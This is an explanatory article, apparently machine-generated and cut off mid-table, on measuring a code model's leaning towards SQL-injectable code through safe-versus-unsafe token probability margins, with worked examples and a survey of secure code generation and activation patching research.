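# Measuring a code model's tendency to write vulnerable code from its token probabilities

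## What a code model computes and what makes a query injectable

A code model is a language model that people use to write programs. It predicts text one token (a short piece of text) at a time, using everything written so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. A developer normally sees only the finished program, but the probabilities also show which alternatives came close. Some researchers use these probabilities as a sign of how strongly a model tends to write insecure code. They calculate a margin, which is the difference between the probability of tokens typical of safe code and the probability of tokens typical of vulnerable code.

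*Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) cites an evaluation of GitHub Copilot, one of the first widely used coding assistants, that found dangerous vulnerabilities in 40% of the programs it wrote for security-relevant tasks. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) later tested 32 models from seven families. In each family, the newest release produced more code that both worked and passed security tests than the oldest did, but every family still produced some working code that was insecure.

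SQL injection is an attack in which a user's input changes the command that a program sends to its database. It suits a measurement based on probabilities because the safe and vulnerable versions of a query can be identical up to a single character, and the point where they diverge is an obvious place to measure the model's probabilities.

### From logits to a program

Before a model can process any text, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens. A token may be a whole word, a word piece, a quotation mark or an operator. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and at each position in a text it computes one number, the logit, for every token in that vocabulary. A higher logit means a likelier next token. Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. If u_i is the logit of token i, its probability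 is

```
p_i = exp(u_i) / (exp(u_1) + exp(u_2) + ... + exp(u_V))
```

where V is the size of the vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes the values sum to one.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four words. The text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the table shows the logit of each possible next word and the resulting probabilities. The last three columns show how temperature, a setting explained below, changes those probabilities.

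| Next word | Logit | Probability | Log-probability | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | −0.81 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | −1.11 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | −1.91 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | −2.51 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.23 |

The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability. It is zero when the token is certain and falls as the token becomes less likely. All four words share the same denominator in the softmax formula, so subtracting one log-probability from another cancels the denominator and leaves the difference between the two logits. Here the logit and log-probability of "all" are each 0.3 higher than those of "the", so "all" is exp(0.3), or about 1.35, times as likely.

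A user supplies a prompt, such as the first lines of a function, and the model extends it with a completion, one token at a time. The model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software running the model picks a token and appends it to the text. These steps repeat on the longer text until a special end token is picked or the completion reaches a length limit. Each chosen token becomes part of the context for the next, so an early choice can commit the model to one way of writing the rest.

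Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so the same model and prompt give the same completion every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so in the example "the" would follow about a third of the time. Most systems sample with a temperature, τ. The model's logits don't depend on τ, but the software divides each logit by it before applying softmax. A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the most probable tokens, and as τ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and at τ = 10 the four words in the example are almost equally likely.

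The probability of a completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. Its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. A completion of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8 has probability 0.36 and log-probability −0.69 − 0.11 − 0.22 = −1.02.

Teacher forcing means feeding a model a fixed text and recording the probability it gives each token, without letting it generate anything. Jurafsky and Martin describe it as part of training, where the model receives the correct preceding tokens instead of its own guesses, but the same procedure can score any existing program.

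### How a query becomes injectable

Programs use the language SQL to send commands to a database. This Python function looks up a customer's orders:

```python
def find_orders(conn, customer):
    sql = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '%s'" % customer
    return conn.execute(sql).fetchall()
```

The percent sign after the string tells Python to paste the value of `customer` in place of `%s`. For a customer called Ada, the database receives a command that ends in `customer = 'Ada'`, and all is well. An attacker can instead type `' OR TRUE; --`, an input that appears in the Python documentation as a warning against building queries this way. The database then receives:

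```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '' OR TRUE; --'
```

The attacker's apostrophe closes the string that the programmer opened. `OR TRUE` makes the condition hold for every row, and the two hyphens turn the leftover apostrophe into a comment, so the function returns everybody's orders.

An attacker can do worse than read other people's data. *CWE-89*, MITRE's entry on SQL injection in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), includes an input that closes the string and then adds a second command, `DELETE FROM items`. Some database servers reject two commands in one request, but on those that accept them, the attacker can run arbitrary commands. The same flaw can also cause errors for honest users. The apostrophe in a customer's name, such as O'Reilly, ends the string early and leaves the database with a command it cannot parse.

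The usual repair is a parameterised query:

```python
def find_orders(conn, customer):
    sql = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?"
    return conn.execute(sql, (customer,)).fetchall()
```

The question mark is a placeholder for the customer's name, which is now passed separately as the second argument to `execute`, so the command text is constant. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, explains that the programmer defines all the SQL first and passes in the values afterwards, so the database can always tell code from data, whatever the user enters. If an attacker enters `tom' or '1'='1` as a user name, the database looks for a user with exactly that name.

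A query is injectable when untrusted input reaches the database as part of the command text. MITRE adds that the program must also have failed to neutralise the characters in the input that have a special meaning in SQL. A programmer who escapes every such character correctly can therefore insert input into a command without making it injectable. OWASP strongly discourages relying on escaping, because the rules differ between databases and it cannot be guaranteed to stop every attack.

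This condition concerns the path that data takes through a program, so a query's appearance can mislead in either direction. A query with the fragment `status = 'open' AND customer = ?` contains apostrophes, but it is safe because they enclose a constant that the programmer wrote. A command built as `"SELECT * FROM " + table + " WHERE id = ?"` has a placeholder but is still injectable if the user controls `table`. Placeholders cannot stand for table or column names, so OWASP recommends that the program match the user's choice against a list of permitted names. The risk also depends on what callers pass to the function. The first version of `find_orders` is harmless in a program that only passes it names from a fixed list, but most reviewers would flag it anyway because the next caller may pass it text from a web form.

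### Counting vulnerable programs or reading probabilities

Researchers usually measure how secure a model's code is by having it write many programs and calculating the vulnerability rate, which is the share that a test, a static analyser (a tool that inspects source code without running it) or a judge finds vulnerable. Some report the share of secure programs instead.

The set-up used by He and Vechev is typical. Each scenario gives the model the beginning of a program and tests for one weakness. The SQL injection scenarios include removing an email address from a database and inserting a user's message. He and Vechev sampled 25 completions per scenario, discarded duplicates and programs that would not compile or parse, and checked the rest with CodeQL, a static analyser. They repeated the whole process to get ten runs with different random seeds. CodeGen, an open code model with 2.7 billion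 parameters, wrote secure code 59.1% of the time across nine kinds of weakness, so its vulnerability rate was about 41%.

A vulnerability rate depends on the tasks and the programming language as well as the model. *The Language of Security* (2026) reports 61 vulnerable programs among 150 that a Qwen model wrote in Python, and only 2 among 148 that it wrote in C. The rate also depends on who or what judges the programs. *A.S.E* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists human reviewers, language models, static analysers and test cases as the methods in use, each with its own errors. Santos de Moura and colleagues used test cases, running every program against attack inputs. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos also ran attacks in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026), but they labelled a program secure only if it passed its functional tests as well. Under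 that rule, a program that doesn't work counts as not secure, so the share of programs that are not secure is larger than the vulnerability rate.

Sampling takes a lot of computation. According to the notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a course on natural language processing, generating each token takes one forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output. Sampling a 60-token function 100 times takes about 6,000 passes. Santos de Moura and colleagues drew 100 samples for each of 119 tasks from each of their models, so they had to generate and run 380,800 programs. Software can save much of this work by processing samples together and reusing earlier computations, but reading the probabilities at one chosen position takes a single pass and needs no test or analyser afterwards.

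Reading the probabilities also gives a graded measure, whereas each sampled program only counts as vulnerable or not. This matters most when a tendency is weak. Take the point just after `customer = ` in the functions above, where one version continues with an apostrophe and the other with a question mark. Suppose a model gives the question mark a probability of 98% and the apostrophe 2%, and the apostrophe always leads to the vulnerable version. At temperature 1, a batch of 25 samples will contain no vulnerable program about 60% of the time. At temperature 0.4, which He and Vechev used for their main results, the probability of an apostrophe falls to about 0.006%, or one sample in about 17,000. Greedy decoding would never produce the vulnerable version. The model's unscaled probability for the apostrophe is 2% in all three cases.

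The practical effect of a 2% leaning towards vulnerable code depends on how people run the model. A developer who always decodes greedily will not get the vulnerable version from that prompt, but might from a slightly different one. Lowering the temperature does not always make a model safer. For the original CodeGen models, He and Vechev found no significant change in the share of secure programs between temperatures 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. A lower temperature raises the probability of the version that is already more likely, and for some prompts that is the vulnerable one, so gains and losses may have roughly cancelled in the average.

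Not every service provides access to a model's token probabilities. Siddiq and colleagues could obtain them for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash through the developers' own interfaces, but not for Qwen3-Coder-Next, because the hosting service they used did not expose its logits. They had to fall back on repeated sampling and on asking the model how confident it was. Anyone may download that model's weights, however, and a researcher who runs an open model on their own hardware can read the logit of every token in the vocabulary at any position.

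## The margin between safe and unsafe tokens

The token margin is the log-probability a model gives to a set of safe tokens at one position, minus the log-probability it gives to a set of unsafe tokens there. A positive margin means that the model leans towards safe code, and a negative margin means that it leans towards vulnerable code.

*A Steering Vector for SQL Injection Vulnerabilities in Phi-1.5*, which Kirill Dubovikov posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2025, defines a margin of this kind for SQL injection. Dubovikov wanted to find which layers of Phi-1.5, a small code model with 1.3 billion parameters, most affect whether it writes an injectable query. The safe set had three tokens, including the question mark, and the unsafe set had six, including the apostrophe. Dubovikov calls the margin a "rough approximate directional metric", meant only to narrow down which layers to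 study more closely.

The post gives no formula for its "mean log-probability margin". The mean could be taken over the tokens in each set or over the eight pairs of prompts in the experiment. If it is taken over the prompts, the post still doesn't specify how to combine the tokens within a set. This matters because the same probabilities can show the model favoring safe tokens under one method of combining them and unsafe tokens under another.

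### Four ways to calculate the margin

Let S be the safe set, with n_S tokens, and U the unsafe set, with n_U tokens. Four natural versions of the margin are:

```
mean:       (sum of log p_i over S) / n_S  −  (sum of log p_j over U) / n_U
summed:     log(sum of p_i over S)  −  log(sum of p_j over U)
likeliest:  log(largest p_i in S)  −  log(largest p_j in U)
pairwise:   log p_a  −  log p_b,   for one chosen a in S and one chosen b in U
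```

The summed version compares the total probability of the safe set with that of the unsafe set. The likeliest-token version compares only the most probable token from each set. The pairwise version compares two tokens that the researcher picks in advance, such as the question mark and the apostrophe.

Researchers who study the inner workings of language models have used all of these versions or close variants of them. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used the pairwise version to compare two names that could end a sentence. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, used the summed version to compare tokens typical of refusing a request with tokens typical of complying. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which concerns weaknesses in models and not in the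 code they write, subtracts the largest wrong-answer logit from the right answer's logit. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses a variant of the mean version, comparing the logit of the right answer to a multiple-choice question with the mean logit of all four options.

Several of these are written in logits, which makes no difference to the result. The pairwise version equals u_a − u_b, because the softmax denominator cancels as it did for "all" and "the" in the four-word example. Call that denominator Z. In the mean version, averaging over a set subtracts log Z exactly once, however many tokens the set has. The margin is therefore the mean logit of the safe set minus the mean logit of the unsafe set. The likeliest-token version reduces to a difference between two logits in the same way. Z cancels in the summed version too, but the logits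 need exponentiating before they are added:

```
log(sum of exp(u_i) over S) − log(sum of exp(u_j) over U)
```

A researcher who has the logits of the listed tokens can therefore calculate any of the four margins without the logits of the rest of the vocabulary. However, the margins do not measure the combined probability of the two sets.

### A worked example

Suppose that a model gives three safe tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.00001, and six unsafe tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.02, 0.01, 0.001, 0.02 and 0.001. Every version of the margin is the logarithm of the ratio of one number for the safe set to one number for the unsafe set. The mean version uses geometric means, which here are the cube root of the product of the three safe probabilities and the sixth root of the product of the six unsafe ones.

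| Version | Safe | Unsafe | Margin | Leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0079 | 0.0096 | −0.19 | unsafe |
| Summed | 0.60001 | 0.252 | +0.87 | safe |
| Likeliest token | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.92 | safe |
| Pairwise, likeliest safe token | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.92 | safe |
| Pairwise, second-likeliest safe token | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.69 | unsafe |

The mean margin is negative even though the model is more than twice as likely to continue with a safe token as with an unsafe one. The cause is the safe token with a probability of 0.00001, which has a log-probability of −11.5 and a weight of one third in the safe average. Removing it would raise the mean margin to +3.14 but barely change the summed margin, because the token contributes only 0.00001 to the safe total of 0.60001.

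A small change in an implausible token's probability can also change the sign of the mean margin. If the probability rose from 0.00001 to 0.0001, the mean margin would go from −0.19 to +0.57, although the model would still choose that token only once in 10,000 samples. Adding a seventh unsafe token with a probability of 0.00001 would lower the unsafe average and raise the mean margin to +0.79, so the model would look safer only because the researcher had listed one more unsafe token.

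The summed version has a different problem with set size. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a margin of zero under the other three versions, but its summed margin would be log(3/6), or −0.69, because the unsafe set has twice as many tokens. Dividing each sum by the number of tokens in the set removes this effect and raises the margin in the example from 0.87 to 1.56. But the result no longer compares the chances of the next token coming from each set, which is the comparison researchers usually want.

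The summed and likeliest-token versions nearly agree here because one token dominates each set. They can differ when the probability is spread over more tokens. If one safe token has a probability of 0.3 and six unsafe tokens have 0.1 each, the likeliest-token margin is +1.10 and the summed margin is −0.69. The likeliest-token margin reflects greedy decoding, which would pick the safe token every time. The summed margin reflects sampling at temperature 1, which would pick an unsafe token twice as often as the safe one.

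The summed version is the natural choice for estimating how often a model starts to write vulnerable code when sampling. The pairwise version is easier to interpret when the safe and vulnerable programs differ by a single token at that position. The mean version is hard to recommend unless every token on both lists is a plausible continuation.

### From a margin to a share

A summed margin m converts directly into the unsafe set's share of the probability held by both sets:

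```
unsafe share = 1 / (1 + exp(m))
```

In the example, the margin m is 0.87 and the unsafe share is 0.252 / 0.852, or about 30%. A margin of zero means an even split. A margin of 2.2 gives an unsafe share of 10%, and a margin of 4.6 gives 1%.

The same formula works for a single pair of tokens but not for the mean version. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) converts an average logit difference of 3.5 between a right and a wrong name into odds of about 33 to 1, so the wrong name's share of the pair is about 3%. For the mean version, putting −0.19 into the formula gives 55%, which is not the share of anything the model would produce.

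A researcher who wants the average unsafe share over several prompts has to convert each margin to a share before averaging. Suppose a model has a margin of +6 on one prompt and −2 on another. Its unsafe shares on the two prompts are 0.2% and 88%, which average 44%. The average margin is +2, which converts to an unsafe share of only 12%.

The 30% figure also leaves out the 15% of probability outside both sets. Those other tokens might start a comment, a new line or a way of building the query that neither list covers. If every unsafe token led to vulnerable code, the vulnerable share of all completions would range from 25%, if none of the unlisted tokens did, to 40%, if all of them did. The 30% is correct only if the unlisted tokens split between safe and vulnerable code in the same proportion as the listed ones.

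With 15% of the probability outside the safe and unsafe tokens, the uncertainty is tolerable, but the margin doesn't show when that share is much larger. If the safe tokens had a total probability of 0.006 and the unsafe tokens 0.00252, the summed margin would still be +0.87, even though the model would choose something else more than 99% of the time. Experiments by Wang and colleagues show how large this share can be in practice. They gave GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, unfinished sentences about two people, such as one in which Mary and John visit a shop and John hands a drink to somebody, so the right final word is "Mary". Over 100,000 sentences, the average logit difference between the right and the wrong name was 3.56, and the right name was the likelier of the two 99.3% of the time. But its average probability was only 49%, and most of the remainder must have gone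 to words that were neither name.

One remedy is to compare one set of tokens with the rest of the vocabulary, so that no token is left out. *Steering to Say No* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, measures the tendency to refuse a request as the log of the summed probability of refusal tokens, such as "Sorry", minus the log of the summed probability of all other tokens. But for code, the researcher has to decide whether unlisted tokens count as safe or unsafe. In the worked example, the margin is +1.09 if they count as safe and +0.41 if they count as unsafe. Reporting the ordinary margin with the total probability of the two sets avoids that decision and still shows how much probability lies outside them.

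### Why interpretability researchers compare logits

Dubovikov's experiment follows the approach of Wang and colleagues, who wanted to know which parts of GPT-2 small pick out the right name. One of their methods was activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains the procedure with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". The researcher runs the model on that prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing one component's activations with the saved ones. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component matters. A common measure of how far the answer has moved is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".

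Zhang and Nanda compared the logit difference with the obvious alternative, the probability of the right answer, and found that probability can miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that lower the score of the right answer, here a name. In one experiment, the right answer's average probability was only 0.03 before the heads' activations were restored, so no head could reduce it by more than 0.03. A head had to reduce it by about 0.027 to count as detected, and one of the two fell short. With a different choice of prompts, the starting probability was 0.0005, and probability missed both heads while the logit difference still found them.

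A margin for code has the same advantage. If a change to the model cuts the probability of an unsafe token from 0.1% to 0.001%, the probability falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the log-probability falls by 4.6.

The choice of measure can also affect where a researcher thinks a computation happens. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda compared the total effect of patching at the last token of the subject (such as "Eiffel Tower") with the total effect at its middle tokens. The last token's effect was 4.33 times as large when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times as large when they measured the logit difference.

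Subtracting one logit from another also removes influences common to both. A head that makes every name more likely doesn't help the model choose between Mary and John. It raises both logits, so their difference stays about the same. When the model chooses between an apostrophe and a question mark, the same subtraction would remove the effect of a component that makes any SQL value more likely.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, add an argument based on how transformers work. Each component adds to the residual stream, the vector that carries a token's representation from layer to layer, and the logits are close to a linear function of that vector after the last layer. A component can therefore easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference, but its effect on a probability depends on the rest of the network. Adding 2 to a logit might raise the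 token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

These arguments support using logit differences to locate components, but they don't show that a logit difference predicts what a model will write. Heimersheim and Nanda accept that accuracy can be a good measure for confirming a finding, because whether the model gets the answer right is in some sense what the researcher cares about. For code, the equivalent of accuracy is the vulnerability rate.

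They also warn that a patch can improve the logit difference by damaging the model. If the model strongly favours the wrong answer, damage that makes its predictions more uniform will lower the wrong answer's log-probability and raise the difference. In a security experiment, this would move a strongly negative margin towards zero and look like progress towards safe code. They advise checking each answer's log-probability separately and calculating several measures, since each takes little extra computation once the model has run. They trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree.

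Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) did not share that preference. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, they built a program that removes connections from a model while trying to preserve its behaviour. The full model had a logit difference of 3.55 on the names task, but during a single run of an early version, the reduced model's difference could be as high as 5.0 or as low as 1.5. A reduced model can therefore have a larger logit difference than the original without behaving like it. They found the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, the "least flawed" of the measures they tried. It covers the whole vocabulary and is never negative, but it cannot show whether a change favoured safe or unsafe tokens.

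Later work has kept the logit difference and added precautions. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) applied it to Python functions whose names or comments contradict what the code does. They measured the margin between the logits of two possible outputs, then divided each patch's effect by the gap between the margins on two versions of a function. Dividing by a gap close to zero makes a tiny effect look very large, so their main robustness check dropped cases with a gap below 0.1 logits. Dubovikov reported plain changes in the margin, which avoids this problem.

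Measuring the change in margin also partly fixes the problem with the mean version. A token that is equally implausible before and after a patch adds the same amount to both averages, so it cancels out. But if the patch makes an implausible safe token ten times as likely, the mean margin of a three-token safe set rises by 0.77, even if the model would still almost never choose that token.

In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) question whether effects measured one at a time still hold when several parts of a model change together. A head that raises a logit difference by 0.5 when patched alone might contribute a different amount once an earlier head has changed, and patching heads one at a time generally cannot reveal this. When they changed two connected heads in GPT-2 small together, the later head's effect shifted by a median of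 only 2.6% of its typical size. This result covers one well-studied pair of heads, so a researcher who adds up margin changes from different layers of a code model would have to repeat the test on that model.

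## Choosing the safe and unsafe tokens

A researcher has to choose the sets of safe and unsafe tokens, and this choice determines what the margin measures. A token belongs in the unsafe set if programs that continue from it are usually vulnerable, and in the safe set if they usually aren't. The code that follows a token also depends on the prompt, so the same token can belong in the safe set for one prompt and the unsafe set for another.

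Researchers have listed tokens by hand, learned a score for every token, compared vulnerable programs with repaired ones, and written rules about phrases. Much of this work had another purpose, such as training a model to write safer code, but each method produces tokens that a researcher could use in a margin.

### Lists written by hand

Dubovikov wrote these lists for SQL injection:

```
safe:    ?    %s    , (
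unsafe:  '    +    {    }    %    format
```

The question mark and `%s` are placeholders. The comma and parenthesis begin the separate argument that contains the values, as in `execute(sql, (customer,))`. Among the unsafe tokens, the apostrophe opens a quoted value inside the SQL text, and the other five are used in Python to insert a value into a string. The plus sign joins two strings, the percent sign fills in a template, and the braces mark where values go in an f-string or a template for the `format` method.

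A list like this needs no training data, and anyone who knows Python can check it quickly, but it covers only the habits its author thought of. Python's SQLite library also accepts named placeholders such as `:customer`, and C# programs often use `@customer`, but neither is in the safe set. PHP joins strings with a dot and can insert a variable directly into a double-quoted string, so a PHP program can build an injectable query with a numeric value without using any of the six unsafe tokens. Dubovikov used the lists only to choose layers. In the final test, which covered five programming languages including PHP, a language model judged the generated code, so these gaps did not affect that result.

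The two lists also conflict, because `%s` begins with a percent sign. If a tokeniser split the placeholder in two, a safe query would start with an unsafe token.

### Scores learned from examples

A researcher can have a program count which tokens appear in secure and vulnerable code, rather than choosing the tokens from memory. *DEEPGUARD* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this as part of a method for making code models write safer programs. The training data were 803 pairs of functions in Python, C and C++, each containing a vulnerable function and its repaired version. The training software raised a token's score by a fixed step when the token appeared in a secure function, lowered it when the token appeared in a vulnerable one, and finally limited all scores to between −1 and 1. If a token appears in both versions of a function, the two changes cancel out, so most tokens end up with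 scores near zero. The tokens with scores far from zero are those that repairs tend to add or remove.

| Leaning secure | Score | Leaning vulnerable | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return` | 1.00 | `format` | −1.00 |
| `if` | 1.00 | `None` | −0.54 |
| `NULL` | 0.99 | `os` | −0.45 |
| `not` | 0.81 | `sql` | −0.42 |
| `subprocess` | 0.75 | `fake` | −0.33 |
| `_len` | 0.75 | `_plan` | −0.30 |

Several of these make sense to a security expert. Programs use `format` to paste values into commands, `os` is part of the risky call `os.system`, and `NULL` and `if` appear in the checks that repairs add to C programs. But `None`, `fake` and `_plan` are not dangerous in themselves, and probably scored low because of the particular functions in the training data. `sql` scored −0.42, even though the safe, repaired version of `find_orders` shown earlier uses that name for the variable holding its parameterised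 query.

Even a sensible score can mislead if the token appears in both the vulnerable and the repaired code. Huang and colleagues give an example of command injection, where user input changes a command sent to the operating system. The token `subprocess` has a score of 0.75, but both versions call `subprocess.check_output`. The vulnerable version inserts a directory name into a string and has the system shell run it, while the repaired version passes the list `['ls', dirname]`, which bypasses the shell.

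Huang and colleagues left punctuation out of the list they published, so it has no scores for the question mark and the apostrophe, the two tokens of most interest for SQL. They also describe the scores as a weak bias and not as calibrated estimates of vulnerability. While the model writes, their software changes every logit as follows:

```
new logit = logit + (1 − prompt score) × token score
```

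The prompt score comes from a separate trained analyser and is close to 1 when the prompt looks secure. At full strength, the logit of `format` falls by 1 and the logit of `return` rises by 1, so the odds of `format` against `return` fall by a factor of about 7.4.

To test whether the scores were informative, Huang and colleagues replaced them with random numbers. The table gives the results for Seed-Coder-8B, an open code model they had already trained for security.

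| Token scores | Programs that work | Secure share of working programs | Both working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 86.6% | 93.2% | 80.7% |
| Learned, same strength for every prompt | 82.6% | 81.0% | 66.9% |
| Random | 70.2% | 87.0% | 61.1% |
| None | 84.8% | 72.5% | 61.5% |

Working programs were much more secure with random scores than with no scores, which is hard to explain if the improvement comes from the meaning of the tokens. Random scores also broke many programs, so the last column is a better test. In that column, the learned scores beat random ones by about 20 percentage points. Most of that advantage disappeared when the software applied the learned scores at half strength to every prompt instead of adjusting them to each prompt. The choice of half strength may explain part of the drop, but the drop suggests that a fixed list of scores is much less effective without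 information about context.

The scores also hurt performance on tasks where security was not at issue. With the scores on, Seed-Coder-8B solved 72.1% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard set of small programming problems, at the first attempt, down from 79.6%. Harmless programs also use tokens such as `format`, for example to print a greeting.

Unlike the list, the analyser works in context, reading the model's internal representation of each token. In a query built as `"WHERE id = '" + user_id + "'"`, it gave security scores near zero to both plus signs and to `user_id`. A fixed list could include the plus sign but not `user_id`, because the name of the variable that holds the dangerous input varies between programs.

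### Differences between matched programs

Comparing a vulnerable program with its repaired version isolates the tokens that differ. In 2023, He and Vechev used this comparison to train a model on the parts of a program that matter for security. They collected the 803 pairs that Huang and colleagues later used, about a quarter of them on SQL injection, and gave each program a mask, a row of ones and zeros marking which tokens the repair changed. They assumed that the changed code determines whether the program is secure and that the rest is neutral.

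For the two versions of `find_orders`, a comparison by character gives:

```
only in the vulnerable version:   '%s'    % customer
only in the safe version:         ?       , (customer,)
```

The result largely agrees with Dubovikov's lists. The one exception is `%s`, which the comparison puts on the unsafe side and Dubovikov put on the safe side. Neither placement is a mistake, because some database libraries use `%s` as their placeholder, and Python also uses it to mark where a value goes in an ordinary string.

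The method depends on clean pairs, and real repairs are often messy. He and Vechev found a change that only altered a directory name, but an earlier dataset had labelled it a security repair because its description contained words such as "path" and "fix". Using that pair would have put a directory name in both the safe and unsafe token sets. Other repairs also tidied up unrelated code. He and Vechev therefore inspected the pairs by hand, and their small collection gave better results, both for security and for whether the programs worked, than one with about 19 times as many unchecked additions.

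A harder problem arises when a repair only adds code. In one of He and Vechev's examples, a function puts users' text into a web page, and the repair passes that text through `markupsafe.escape`, which makes any malicious script harmless. The repair removes nothing, so the mask for the vulnerable version is all zeros. He and Vechev handled this by marking whole lines in vulnerable programs and single characters in secure ones. That gave their model something to learn from, but it would not help with a margin, because the unsafe set would fill with ordinary tokens from the line, such as `content` and `await`.

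Pairs made to order avoid some of these difficulties. Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026), in *Many Repairs, One Direction*, assembled 48,000 of them to study how models represent mistakes in cryptography. They had language models write 12,000 programs in Java, TypeScript, C# and Python, then rewrite each into secure and insecure versions that differ in a single decision. The corpus covers ten kinds of mistake, none of them SQL injection. In several, the decision comes down to one name or number:

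| Decision | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption mode | CBC | ECB |
| Hash function | SHA-256 | SHA-1 |
| Length of an RSA key | 2048 bits | 1024 bits |
| Rounds used to turn a password into a key | 100,000 | 100 |

ECB encrypts identical blocks of data identically, so patterns in the original remain visible. Switching to CBC hides them. Each pair of programs comes in four layouts. The program either passes the value directly to the cryptographic function or stores it in a variable first, and it either creates the value inline or gets it from a helper function. The same name or number distinguishes the two versions in every layout, but its position in the program changes.

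For some of the ten mistakes, the safe and unsafe tokens still can't be fully listed. In one pair, the secure program creates a random key with `secrets.token_bytes(32)` and the insecure one uses a fixed phrase. `secrets` could go in the safe set, but the insecure key could be any phrase. The closest thing to an unsafe token is the quotation mark that opens the phrase, which also opens every harmless string in the program. The corpus is also tidier than real code, and Lu and colleagues have not yet tested their findings on programs written by people.

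### Required and forbidden phrases

A researcher can also write task-specific rules for phrases longer than one token. Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024) did this in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* for CodeGuard+, a set of 91 programming tasks that cover 34 kinds of weakness. For each task, they specified phrases the code should contain, phrases it must not contain, or both. They then changed how the software picks tokens so that it steers towards the required phrases and avoids the forbidden ones.

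For 42 of the tasks, the rule is to use a safe library function. A program that returns a file requested by a user should contain `send_from_directory` and should not contain `send_file`. In the tasks on command injection, nothing is required and three phrases are forbidden:

```
+ {var}        format({var})        % {var}
```

Here `{var}` stands for the name of the variable that holds the user's input. Fu and colleagues take this name from the prompt. They also use such templates against SQL injection. The templates are a clear improvement on Dubovikov's unsafe set, which includes the plus sign wherever it occurs. If the input is in `email`, the rule forbids `+ email` but allows the program to join two constants.

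The rules also miss some vulnerable code. The vulnerable program in Huang and colleagues' example of command injection contains the f-string `f'ls {dirname}'`, which matches none of the three phrases. The rules would also miss a program that copies `email` into a variable called `address` and then uses `+ address`. Because each phrase is several tokens long, a margin read at one position must use either the probability of the first token, the plus sign, or the probability of `email` after the model has written the plus sign.

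Simple rules still helped, raising the share of CodeGen's programs that both worked and were secure from about 34% to 51%. Fu and colleagues say that an undergraduate security course is enough preparation to write such rules, but someone has to write them for every task, because a rule that names the right variable on one prompt is useless on the next.

### Tokens chosen by another model

Fixed lists and rules cannot adapt to programs their author has not seen, so some researchers let a second model judge the tokens in context. Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, used a large model as a teacher while training a smaller one. After the smaller model wrote a program, the teacher picked out the tokens that implemented something secure, so each program had its own safe set. Each token in that set earned a fixed reward.

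Quan and colleagues did not build an unsafe set in the same way. If the teacher found a vulnerability, the training software spread a penalty evenly over all the tokens in the program. They explain that vulnerabilities "are rarely caused directly by a single token" and come instead from faults such as missing logic or inadequate checks. The rewards appear to have helped, since the share of C and C++ programs that both worked and were secure fell from 38.5% to 30.8% without this reward scheme. The teacher can mark only finished programs, so a researcher who wants to measure a margin before the model writes anything would have to use tokens marked in earlier programs.

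A second model can also act while the first is writing. *CoGate* (2026) describes a method, taken from the earlier CoSec+, in which a small model trained for security proposes each token. The software accepts the token if the main model's probability for it is more than 0.3 times the small model's. Otherwise, it draws a token from the main model alone. For example, if the small model proposes a question mark with a probability of 60%, the software accepts it only if the main model's probability is above 18%.

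A researcher could turn this into a measure by comparing the two models' log-probabilities for each token. Unlike a list, this measure would take account of everything written so far. But it would show how far the main model departs from the small one, so the small model's mistakes would affect the results, and the measure would be useful only if the small model is reliable.

### The SQL lists on real lines of code

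The table applies Dubovikov's lists to nine database calls. In these examples, `%s` counts as a single token, and `order_id`, `customer`, `name`, `table` and `choice` all hold text from a web form. `TABLES` is a dictionary, written by the programmer, of permitted table names.

| Line | Safe tokens | Unsafe tokens | Injectable? |
|---|---|---|---|
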